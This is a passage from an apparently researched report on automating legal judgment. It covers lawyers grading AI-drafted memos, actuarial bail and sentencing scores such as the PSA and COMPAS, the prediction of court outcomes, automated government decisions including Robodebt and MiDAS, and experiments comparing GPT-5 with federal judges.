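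Another reader of the blog distinguished applying a framework someone else has supplied from building one for a messy situation, such as advising a client in an emotionally and strategically difficult case. The trial tested only the first kind of reasoning.

In the last task, weak memos improved when students revised them with Gemini. More worryingly, strong ones often got worse, and the best lost as many as eight points. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted smoother wording that blurred their meaning. If so, they showed automation bias even though they had just done better alone. However, a memo with a very high mark has usually had some luck with its grader, so its mark would tend to fall on a second grading even if the memo had not changed. Since no group revised without AI, the trial cannot show how much of the fall was due to Gemini.

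Other experiments have found harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but once it was removed they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Instructions may explain some of the difference from the Minnesota study, whose students were told to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions. Julian Nyarko, a Stanford law professor, called the evidence "complicated" in Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026).

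None of these trials lasted long enough to measure AI's long-term effects on how lawyers learn, which is what most worries law professors. Schwarcz says that nobody has data on these effects, and he is cautious about first-year students using AI. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that productivity studies overlook how lawyers learn, which is largely by doing junior work under supervision. If so, firms that use AI to improve their memos now could have fewer senior lawyers in ten years who can spot errors in them.

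### Lawyers as graders

All the drafting trials rely on lawyers or professors to recognise good work. A Stanford study used professors' preferences to compare AI with experts directly. According to the website devtake, law professors and two AI systems answered the same 40 questions, which ranged from recalling a case to arguing about policy. The professors judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI answer about 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every professor except one.

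Answers to questions are shorter and simpler than most legal work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how well lawyers can grade longer work. Its 30 tasks, which included drafting counterarguments to a brief and advising a client on what it may do before a merger closes, came from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote drafts at three levels of quality, which the researchers set by telling the model how deep, precise and complete to be. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then graded the drafts. Because they graded no human work for comparison, the study tests the graders and not the model.

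The lawyers graded drafts in two ways. With a rubric, they gave points for items on a list that experts had written for that task. In a pairwise comparison, they chose the better of two drafts. The rubric scores put the better draft ahead in 54 per cent of comparisons and the direct choices did so in 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each direct choice also took less than half as long as a rubric judgment.

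The rubrics failed mainly because the better and the worse draft earned the same points in about three quarters of single-criterion comparisons. The criteria mostly left out whatever made one draft better.

When the lawyers chose directly between drafts, each lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the others in only 66.2 per cent of cases. Some of this disagreement arose because the lawyers usually saw different versions of the drafts. Length seems to matter too. The better drafts were generally longer, and after 300 further comparisons in which they were shorter, the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better drafts was associated with length. They caution that this need not be a bias, since a more thorough memo is often longer for good reason. But a client may prefer a shorter memo, and a language model can easily add two pages.

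The Vals AI benchmark grades legal work with rubrics, while GDPval, which covers tasks from many professions including law, uses pairwise comparisons. A model could do well on one and poorly on the other with the same work. The 75 per cent in the Stanford study is more convincing than a rubric score would be, but we can't tell from it whether the professors preferred answers because the law was better or because the answers were fuller.

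OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is also about as good as lawyers at this kind of grading. It chose the better of two drafts from adjacent quality levels 67 to 69% of the time, close to the lawyers' overall rate. But the lawyers disagree so often that a model could easily match them without having a senior lawyer's judgment, perhaps just by following the same surface cues.

The difficulty of grading also distorts the order in which tasks seem to be automated. Anyone can check in a minute whether a case exists. It is harder to catch a memo that leads with the weaker of two arguments, and a third of the lawyers who read it may think that argument is the stronger one. Courts have therefore issued 2,000 decisions about failures of retrieval and very few about failures of judgment. Drafting appears to be ahead of research partly because its errors are harder to check.

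## Risk scores and the prediction of court decisions

Judges exercise discretion when they set bail or pass sentence, and so do parole boards. The Illinois parole board was consulting a formula by 1933, before anyone had built an electronic computer and almost eighty years before a court approved predictive coding. This early use is evidence against the claim that automation reaches discretion last. The formulas predicted how a person would behave, so their use is consistent with the retrieval-first claim only if that prediction is a small part of the decision, which is plausible for sentencing but not for bail.

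### Adding up a score

To build an actuarial risk score, researchers look at past cases, find which recorded facts went with a bad outcome, and give each fact points. Many US courts use one such score, the Public Safety Assessment, at bail to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again if the judge releases him before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*.

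Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for theft. He has a charge pending from an earlier arrest, one conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence) and one missed hearing last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for the risk of a new arrest:

| Factor | His record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | 2 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 3 |
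| Misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 |
| Felony conviction | No | 0 |
| Violent conviction | None | 0 |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | One | 1 |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | No | 0 |
| Total | | 7 |

The defendant's seven points for the risk of a new arrest convert to a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. If police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, he would have had five points and a score of 4. On similar tables, he scores 4 out of 6 for the risk of missing a hearing and gets no warning flag for violence. Local officials have agreed in advance on a grid that matches the scores to conditions of release, such as regular check-ins.

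A clerk could do this sum on paper, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits it, to avoid human error. Courts that use the tool must therefore automate the calculation, but the organisation's page *How the PSA Works* states that the assessment does not replace judicial discretion.

### From parole tables to COMPAS

Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published the first influential score of this kind in 1928. He studied 3,000 men whom Illinois had paroled, comparing them on 21 factors such as their offence and work record. He gave a man one point for each factor on which his group had broken parole less often than average. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5 per cent had broken parole, compared with 76 per cent of those with four or fewer. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Burgess tested it on the same men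 he had used to work out the points.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same outcome. The formula did at least as well in all but one. Meehl also gave an example of when a person should overrule a formula. An equation might give a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the equation. The value of letting judges override risk scores depends on how often they have noticed a fact like the broken leg.

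The federal parole board gave scores more weight in the early 1970s. Its guidelines gave a range of months to serve for each combination of the seriousness of the offence and a score for the prisoner's record. Examiners could go outside the range if they gave written reasons, so the score helped determine the outcome unless an examiner objected.

Probation and parole departments used risk tools before sentencing judges did, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) recounts. A company called Northpointe made one of these tools, COMPAS, which uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe kept the weights secret, but the points used in the Public Safety Assessment, another risk tool, are public.

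### Bail in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hundreds of thousands of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Comparing the model with judges is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may have jailed some of them for good reasons that are not in the file. If so, a model that would release them looks safer than it is.

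The researchers used the fact that New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80 of a similar 100. The researchers start with the 90, whose later conduct is on record, and let the algorithm choose ten of them to jail. They then compare the conduct of the remaining 80 with that of the strict judges' 80, without guessing how any jailed person would have behaved. The method can only test jailing more people, so it can't show what would happen if a court released defendants whom even lenient judges jail.

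The study's best-known estimate assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. In that simulation, the algorithm cut crime, which in this study includes missed hearings, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released then missed a hearing. The simulation also assumes that courts always follow the algorithm, which real judges don't.

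### When judges override the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations, rejecting about 12 per cent of those to release and more than half of those to detain. Release rates still fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain, which shows that it influenced the judges.

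On average, the overrides raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, compared with letting the algorithm release the same number of people. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent could have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, which fits Meehl's point that people can improve on a formula when they know something relevant that it leaves out. These judges were no more experienced than their colleagues, but in a survey they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm did not consider.

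These percentages depend on an estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with different release rates and extended the trend to a judge who releases everyone. Without that step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. The economist Ashesh Rambachan more cautiously estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges in New York make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

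Sentencing is different because judges may legitimately have goals besides reducing reoffending. Virginia began using risk scores in the early 2000s to divert low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. The overall incarceration rate did not change, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

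Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. Some overrides that look like bad predictions may therefore be good sentencing, and Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overstated judges' errors for this reason. The scores also predicted poorly, explaining less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending even under ideal conditions.

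### What a score may not decide

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed that he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the formula was secret, and that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence.

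In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn the judge that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and that some studies found it may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. The court reasoned that COMPAS predicts reoffending, while a sentence also serves to punish and deter.

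The limits in *Loomis* are hard to enforce because nobody can observe whether a judge relies on the score. The chief justice wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but nobody can check that. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, pointed out that, other things being equal, a high score will still make a lenient sentence much less likely.

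### Forecasting what a court will do

Other software predicts what the court itself will do, which matters to anyone deciding whether to settle. In a 2002 project, a model correctly predicted the outcome of 75 per cent of that term's US Supreme Court cases, compared with 59 per cent for a set of experts. The model used a few facts about each case, such as its subject and the court it came from, and no legal argument.

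In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman extended this approach to the Court's decisions from 1816 to 2015, predicting each case only from information available beforehand. Their model correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of about 28,000 decisions. Always guessing "reverse" would also be right in most modern cases, because the Court has reversed most of the rulings it agreed to review. Over the last century, the model beat a guessing rule tuned to the data by nearly 5 per cent.

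A model can also predict votes without understanding the law. Hamilton (2023), in *Blind Judgement*, trained nine copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, each on the opinions of one justice. Together they predicted 60 per cent of 96 cases correctly while citing precedents that did not exist. Hamilton suggests that the Court's decisions may not always rest on coherent legal reasons. But the result is weak evidence for this view, because with only 96 cases, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from chance.

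### Predicting from the answer

A more basic fault in most studies that predict rulings from text is that the text reveals the ruling. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, count more than a hundred papers that claim to predict court outcomes, and object that many of them use the text of the final judgment, which contains the verdict. Deleting the verdict does not solve the problem, because judges choose and phrase the facts to support a conclusion they have already reached. In the bottling-machine case, a summary stating that the seller "failed to establish" when it booked its ship reveals who won.

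Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured shortcut learning on 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals. They sorted 5,000 three-word phrases and marked 200 as likely to give away the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". A model given only those 200 phrases outperformed doctoral students in employment law who had read the case summaries. Masking the phrases and retraining barely reduced accuracy, so the researchers conclude that the text also contains a legitimate signal. But the masking may have missed many giveaways, since a law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the sorting only 53 per cent of the time.

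The better solution is to use only documents filed before the outcome. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, did so for 102,721 US civil cases. At each new filing, their model finds similar cases that had already ended and uses their outcomes to estimate the chances of a win, a loss or a settlement for the plaintiff. It was right 61 per cent of the time, while the most common outcome, a loss, accounted for 44 per cent of cases. When it gave a win or a loss more than 90 per cent probability, it was right 95 to 97 per cent of the time. Business disputes were among the hardest to predict, so the model would probably be little help to a lawyer in the bottling-machine case. The study did not test lawyers on the same cases, so it doesn't show whether the model matches them.

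Language models can predict some parts of a criminal judgment much better than others. *VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of cooperating models on Chinese judgments issued after 1 January 2025, too late for the models to have seen them in training. The system identified the right article of the criminal law in 90.6 per cent of cases and the right charge in 85.8 per cent, but the right band for the prison term in only 45.7 per cent. The facts came from the judgments themselves, so hindsight in how they were written may have helped the system.

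This looks like the order that the retrieval-first claim predicts, with discretion last, though the law usually permits a range of prison terms and the test counts only the court's choice as correct. A second judge might have missed that choice nearly as often, but the study gives no score for one. The low figure shows that sentences are hard to predict, but a machine might still be able to choose a reasonable one.

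### Prediction, advice and decision

Predicting that a judge will jail the 22-year-old, advising her to jail him, and deciding to jail him are separate tasks. Forecasts of rulings automate only the prediction. Bail tools go further, because the grid turns a prediction about the defendant into a recommendation to the judge. Judges still made the decision in every court described here, although models have since decided cases in experiments.

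For sentencing, the retrieval-first claim is fairly consistent with this evidence, since predicting reoffending is only part of what a judge must weigh. Bail is a much harder case for the claim because, in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Once a machine has estimated that risk, the main question left is how much risk to accept, and the officials who design the grid decide that in advance for every defendant. The researchers estimate that automating release decisions would substantially reduce misconduct there, so a lack of capability does not explain why judges still make them. A legislature could give the score authority without a better model by removing the judge's power to override it, and some governments already issue simpler decisions with no official involved.

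## Government decisions made without a human

A German tax office can assess a person's income tax without any official looking at her return. She must pay or appeal, as she would if an official had made the assessment. The software's decision is therefore binding, a status that courts have refused to give bail scores, although the software is far simpler than the classifiers lawyers use to review documents. Defenders of the retrieval-first claim can answer that such programs only apply rules and leave judgment to people. The strength of that answer depends on who wrote the rule and what officials did before it existed.

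### A refund rule and a tax rule

Remus and Levy illustrate rule-based decisions with Modria, a Californian firm that marketed online dispute resolution software, which handles disputes from complaint to outcome. One rule in such a system could be to refund the full amount and close the case if the customer is low risk, has never filed a dispute before, and is disputing less than ten dollars.

The program checks three facts and acts. Nobody finds out whether the parcel really arrived broken, presumably because an investigation would cost more than the refund. The label "low risk" also has to be assigned somehow, so a rule that looks purely mechanical can depend on a prediction like the ones behind bail scores.

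One such system, eBay's resolution centre, processed about 60 million small disputes a year at its peak, more than the US civil courts, according to *(A)I rest my case* (Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed, 2026). In another kind of system, each side privately enters the figure it would accept and an algorithm checks whether the two ranges overlap. Some insurers also settle simple claims without a human adjuster. Remus and Levy point out that most of these disputes were too small for anyone to hire a lawyer, so the software did the work of lawyers and judges in cases that would never have reached them.

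A tax assessment involves more arithmetic but works the same way. Suppose a country taxes income above €12,000 at 20 per cent, and an employer reports paying a worker €40,000 and withholding €6,000. The software subtracts the allowance, calculates 20 per cent of the remaining €28,000, which is €5,600, and orders a refund of €400. To set a speeding fine, software needs only the limit, the measured speed and a table of penalties.

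Neither program can take account of a fact that nobody gave it, such as an unusual work expense or a driver who was rushing someone to hospital. A well-designed system therefore needs ways to send cases to a person. A German tax return goes to an official if risk-management software flags it, if staff pick it for a random check, or if the taxpayer requests this in a special section of the form.

### Where German law draws the line

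German offices began automating routine mass decisions in the 1960s, but federal law on fully automated decisions dates only from 2017. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, describe how that law works. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if another legal provision allows it for that type of decision and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is the leeway an official has in applying an open-ended term, as when an examiner grades an essay, and courts review the use of that leeway only in part.

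These exclusions do not cover every question on which competent people disagree. A statute may require an official to refuse a permit if there is a "prevailing public interest" against it. Two officials could disagree about that, but the law treats the question as having one right answer, which a court can review in full. Some scholars read the section as keeping software out of such cases anyway, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no basis for that reading in its legislative history. On a literal reading, German law could let a machine make a contested judgment, as long as a court can review it in full.

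The German tax code has a looser test. It allows a fully automated assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, so more cases can be automated as the software improves. Bavaria's 2022 digital law drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions, but requires authorities to check regularly that their algorithms are appropriate and objective, and to offer people advice and hearings from a human.

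Despite these permissions, German authorities have barely used full automation. Outside tax, the main examples are broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. German law also classes a traffic light's signals as administrative orders. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer attribute the limited use more to practical difficulties than to technical limits. Offices may also avoid full automation because an automated decision that required discretion may be void.

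### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. The right applies whether the decision follows a rule or involves discretion. A simple automated tax calculation therefore needs legal authorisation, and a legislature could authorise a much harder decision in the same way.

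In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what "solely" means when a person acts on a machine's advice. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weights secret, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

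Under the ruling, if a bank clerk almost always follows a score, the score counts as the decision even though she signs off. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one commentator's objection that this makes the law harder to apply, because it is easier to prove that a person took part than to prove how much the machine influenced her. The Wisconsin court that limited the use of COMPAS in sentencing had the same difficulty.

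Britain has since relaxed its version of Article 22, moving from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", as Erskine-Fox puts it in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine. They must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

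The British test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify by regulation what counts. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on the British public sector, argues that human review must be more than a formality. The Act sets a lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so an official who approves every recommendation without reading it would be enough.

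### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, gave software authority to decide who had been overpaid social security, though the software lacked the data to do so. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The software divided each person's total income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

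Suppose a man had no work for the first 13 fortnights of a year, truthfully reported no income and received benefits. He then took a job at A$2,000 a fortnight and stopped claiming. The tax office recorded A$26,000 for the year, which the software spread over 26 fortnights as A$1,000 each. He therefore appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefits. If he did not send enough evidence to explain the difference, the system decided that he owed a debt.

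Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would look into a mismatch between two figures and contact the person, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The officer had to judge whether the mismatch was evidence of an overpayment. The scheme removed that judgment and by default required people to disprove debts that the government had never established. The official inquiry found no meaningful human intervention in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

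According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The debts were unlawful because income averaging alone was not evidence of what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. Some of those people may still have owed something, so these figures do not give an error rate in the usual sense.

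The flaw was simple, but the government took years to correct it. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, and the government had received legal advice that it was unlawful, but the scheme continued until a class action began in November 2019. The government promised refunds and agreed to pay A$112 million in a settlement that the court approved in 2021. After new evidence emerged, the court replaced that settlement on 23 June 2026 with one that adds A$475 million in compensation. The judge wrote of many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

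### MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake with a more serious accusation. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with employers' records. When the two differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer checked. If no answer came within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud. Penalties reached four times the amount in dispute, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

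Fraud requires intent, so an investigator normally has to decide whether someone lied or made an honest mistake. MiDAS treated silence or a wrong answer on a form as proof of intent.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. Of about 40,000 that the system had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Of about 22,600 in which staff had some involvement, 44 per cent were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference is not an exact measure of how much the staff helped. But the 44 per cent error rate shows that staff involvement was a poor safeguard when staff started from the system's accusation.

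The agency stopped making findings by computer alone in 2015, after less than two years. But Michigan's highest court did not confirm until 2022 that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state settled for $20 million later that year.

Both systems are strong evidence that an institution can automate a decision long before a machine can make it well. Each had authority before anyone had shown it could do the task, and neither would have passed even a small test against files that a competent investigator had checked.

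### Officials and language models

The public record for 2025 and 2026 mostly shows governments using language models to help officials read and write, with an official still making the decision:

- **Asylum in Britain.** The Home Office tested one tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches information about applicants' home countries. Its 2025 evaluation found that the summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes a case, but it had to remove 9 per cent of them because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Caseworkers still decided the claims.
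- **Unemployment benefits in Nevada.** In 2024 the state contracted with Google for a tool that reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and drafts a ruling for a human referee to review.
- **Administration in Baden-Württemberg.** This German state has an assistant called F13, developed by the start-up Aleph Alpha, that helps civil servants with research and drafting.

These examples are not a complete list, and an official's signature does not show how much the official read, as with contract reviews. The Nevada tool comes closest to making the decision, because the referee starts from a proposed outcome. If she almost always accepted it, the draft would count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, although that ruling does not apply in Nevada.

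Older software has more power over decisions. In Australia a program now calculates support packages for elderly people, according to an April 2026 opinion piece in The New Daily. A human assessor interviews the person and enters the data but cannot override the result. This reverses the order that the retrieval-first claim predicts, because the program makes the decision from facts the assessor gathers.

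Robodebt did not stop the government from making decisions without a human. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services and a body to audit them. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*), but it was still consulting on a framework when the Human Technology Institute (2025) made its submission in January 2025.

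There are good reasons to give a simple program more authority than a capable one. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German authorities mainly use deterministic programs, which give the same answer to the same inputs and let officials trace each step. German constitutional doctrine also requires an unbroken chain of legitimacy from voters to every exercise of state power, which is hard to reconcile with a system that nobody can explain. But Robodebt's rule was also traceable, and officials could have seen that it was wrong because they could explain how it worked.

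### Turning a judgment into a rule

A defender of the retrieval-first claim could say that none of these programs exercised judgment, because officials had replaced a hard question with an easy one that software could answer, such as "did the claimant reply within ten days?" On this view, judgment is still the last thing machines will learn.

This describes Robodebt, MiDAS and the refund rule well. The bail grid, which fixes in advance how much risk a court will accept, is a milder example. The reply is therefore right as a claim about capability. SCHUFA's score fits less well, because no rule required banks to refuse people with low scores. Banks came to follow a statistical prediction, and the decision moved to the machine without anyone redefining it.

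A forecast of when machines will take over decisions has to include cases where an institution replaces judgment with a rule. People accused of fraud by MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system, faced the same penalties as people accused by an investigator. An institution can adopt a rule without waiting for better AI, so its choice depends more on cost, political pressure and the risk of being sued than on what machines can do.

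Whether a fixed rule can lawfully replace individual judgment depends partly on who makes the change. When a legislature sets a flat allowance instead of asking officials to assess each family's needs, it gives up some precision openly, and voters can object. Robodebt's administrators had no authority to make such a change, because the law still required evidence of a real overpayment.

In German law, officials with discretion may have only one lawful choice in a particular case, or they may have adopted internal guidelines that bind them to use their discretion in a fixed way. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that full automation may be lawful in the first situation and describe the second as borderline. If courts accept that such guidelines are enough, an agency with legal permission to automate could bring a discretionary decision within section 35a by making its guidelines stricter.

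## Experiments that compare language models with judges

The programs that assess German taxes can only apply rules that someone has written for them. A language model can read the briefs and earlier cases relevant to a dispute and write a reasoned decision, so researchers have given models the same cases that judges decided in earlier experiments. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the law every time, while US federal judges did so about half the time. The implications for judgment depend on whether the judges who departed from the law made mistakes or used discretion that the law gave them.

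### A speed limit and a reasonable speed

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule. It fixes in advance which fact matters, so a police officer with a radar gun can apply it. A law requiring drivers to keep to a reasonable speed is a standard. Someone has to decide afterwards whether 60 kilometres an hour was reasonable on a dry, empty road at dawn, and two good judges could disagree.

Legal formalism is the view that judges should do what the rules require and ignore everything else. The legal philosopher Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, found that the word's various uses share the idea that rules narrow a decision-maker's choices. A formalist judge would fine a driver for speeding even if the driver was taking an injured child to hospital. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to fairness and consequences, and many realists think they should. Surden (2024) recounts in *The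 Law of Conservation of Judgment* that the strictest formalists have hoped since Jeremy Bentham's time for laws that a machine could apply.

A standard can become a rule. If courts repeatedly hold that driving at 60 is unreasonable on a certain kind of road, a judge who finds it reasonable may be wrong, or may be using discretion that the wording of the law still gives her.

### A war-crimes appeal

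In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the judges had received the briefs and the record with small changes. Spamann and Klöhn had made four versions of the case by varying whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. If judges are formalists, their rulings should depend on the precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant seems.

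A sympathetic defendant swayed the judges, and precedent influenced them less than it did law students who took the same test. GPT-4o decided like the students, following precedent and ignoring sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, describes how the researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but it still treated the defendant's character as legally irrelevant.

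Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o was the worse judge. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their reasoning: GPT-4o performed nearly the same as the students, so anyone who ranks it above the judges must rank students above them too. Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the same point in a lecture in April 2026 by asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

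This argument assumes that judges differ from students because of skill, but the difference could come from habit or from the freedom of not being graded. The evidence is also limited, because the 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, or about eight per version, and a war-crimes appeal is very different from a federal judge's ordinary work.

### Which state's law?

The next experiment reused a case that Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes each to decide it. A woman is severely injured in a car accident while her friend is driving, and a court has put her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

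In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, whose rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it sat in South Dakota, whose standard makes the judge ask which state has the "most significant relationship" with the dispute and then use that state's law. South Dakota's courts had looked to the state where both parties lived, so Klerman and Spamann treated that state's law as the correct answer. The accident always happened in one of the two states, and both parties always lived in the other. Klerman and Spamann also varied which party was more likeable, for instance by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. Together these changes produced eight versions.

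Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the same materials word for word, including the full text of every case the parties cited. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times. All 200 decisions matched the answer that Klerman and Spamann had treated as correct, compared with 32 of the judges' 61 decisions (52 per cent).

| Court | Accident in | Correct law | Judges who followed it | GPT-5 |
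|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

Posner and Saran accept that 200 runs of one model are more like questioning one person repeatedly than polling 200 judges. But a fixed bias could not have produced the result. A model that always chose Kansas, always chose the place of the accident or always favoured the likeable party would have been right exactly half the time, so to do better a model had to change its answer when the governing law changed. GPT-4.1, an older model, for example, always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it preferred the state where the parties lived whatever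 the law required.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 and GPT-4o 90. Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-5's training data might have included the original study. When they asked it where the materials came from, none of its answers named the study, and several credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

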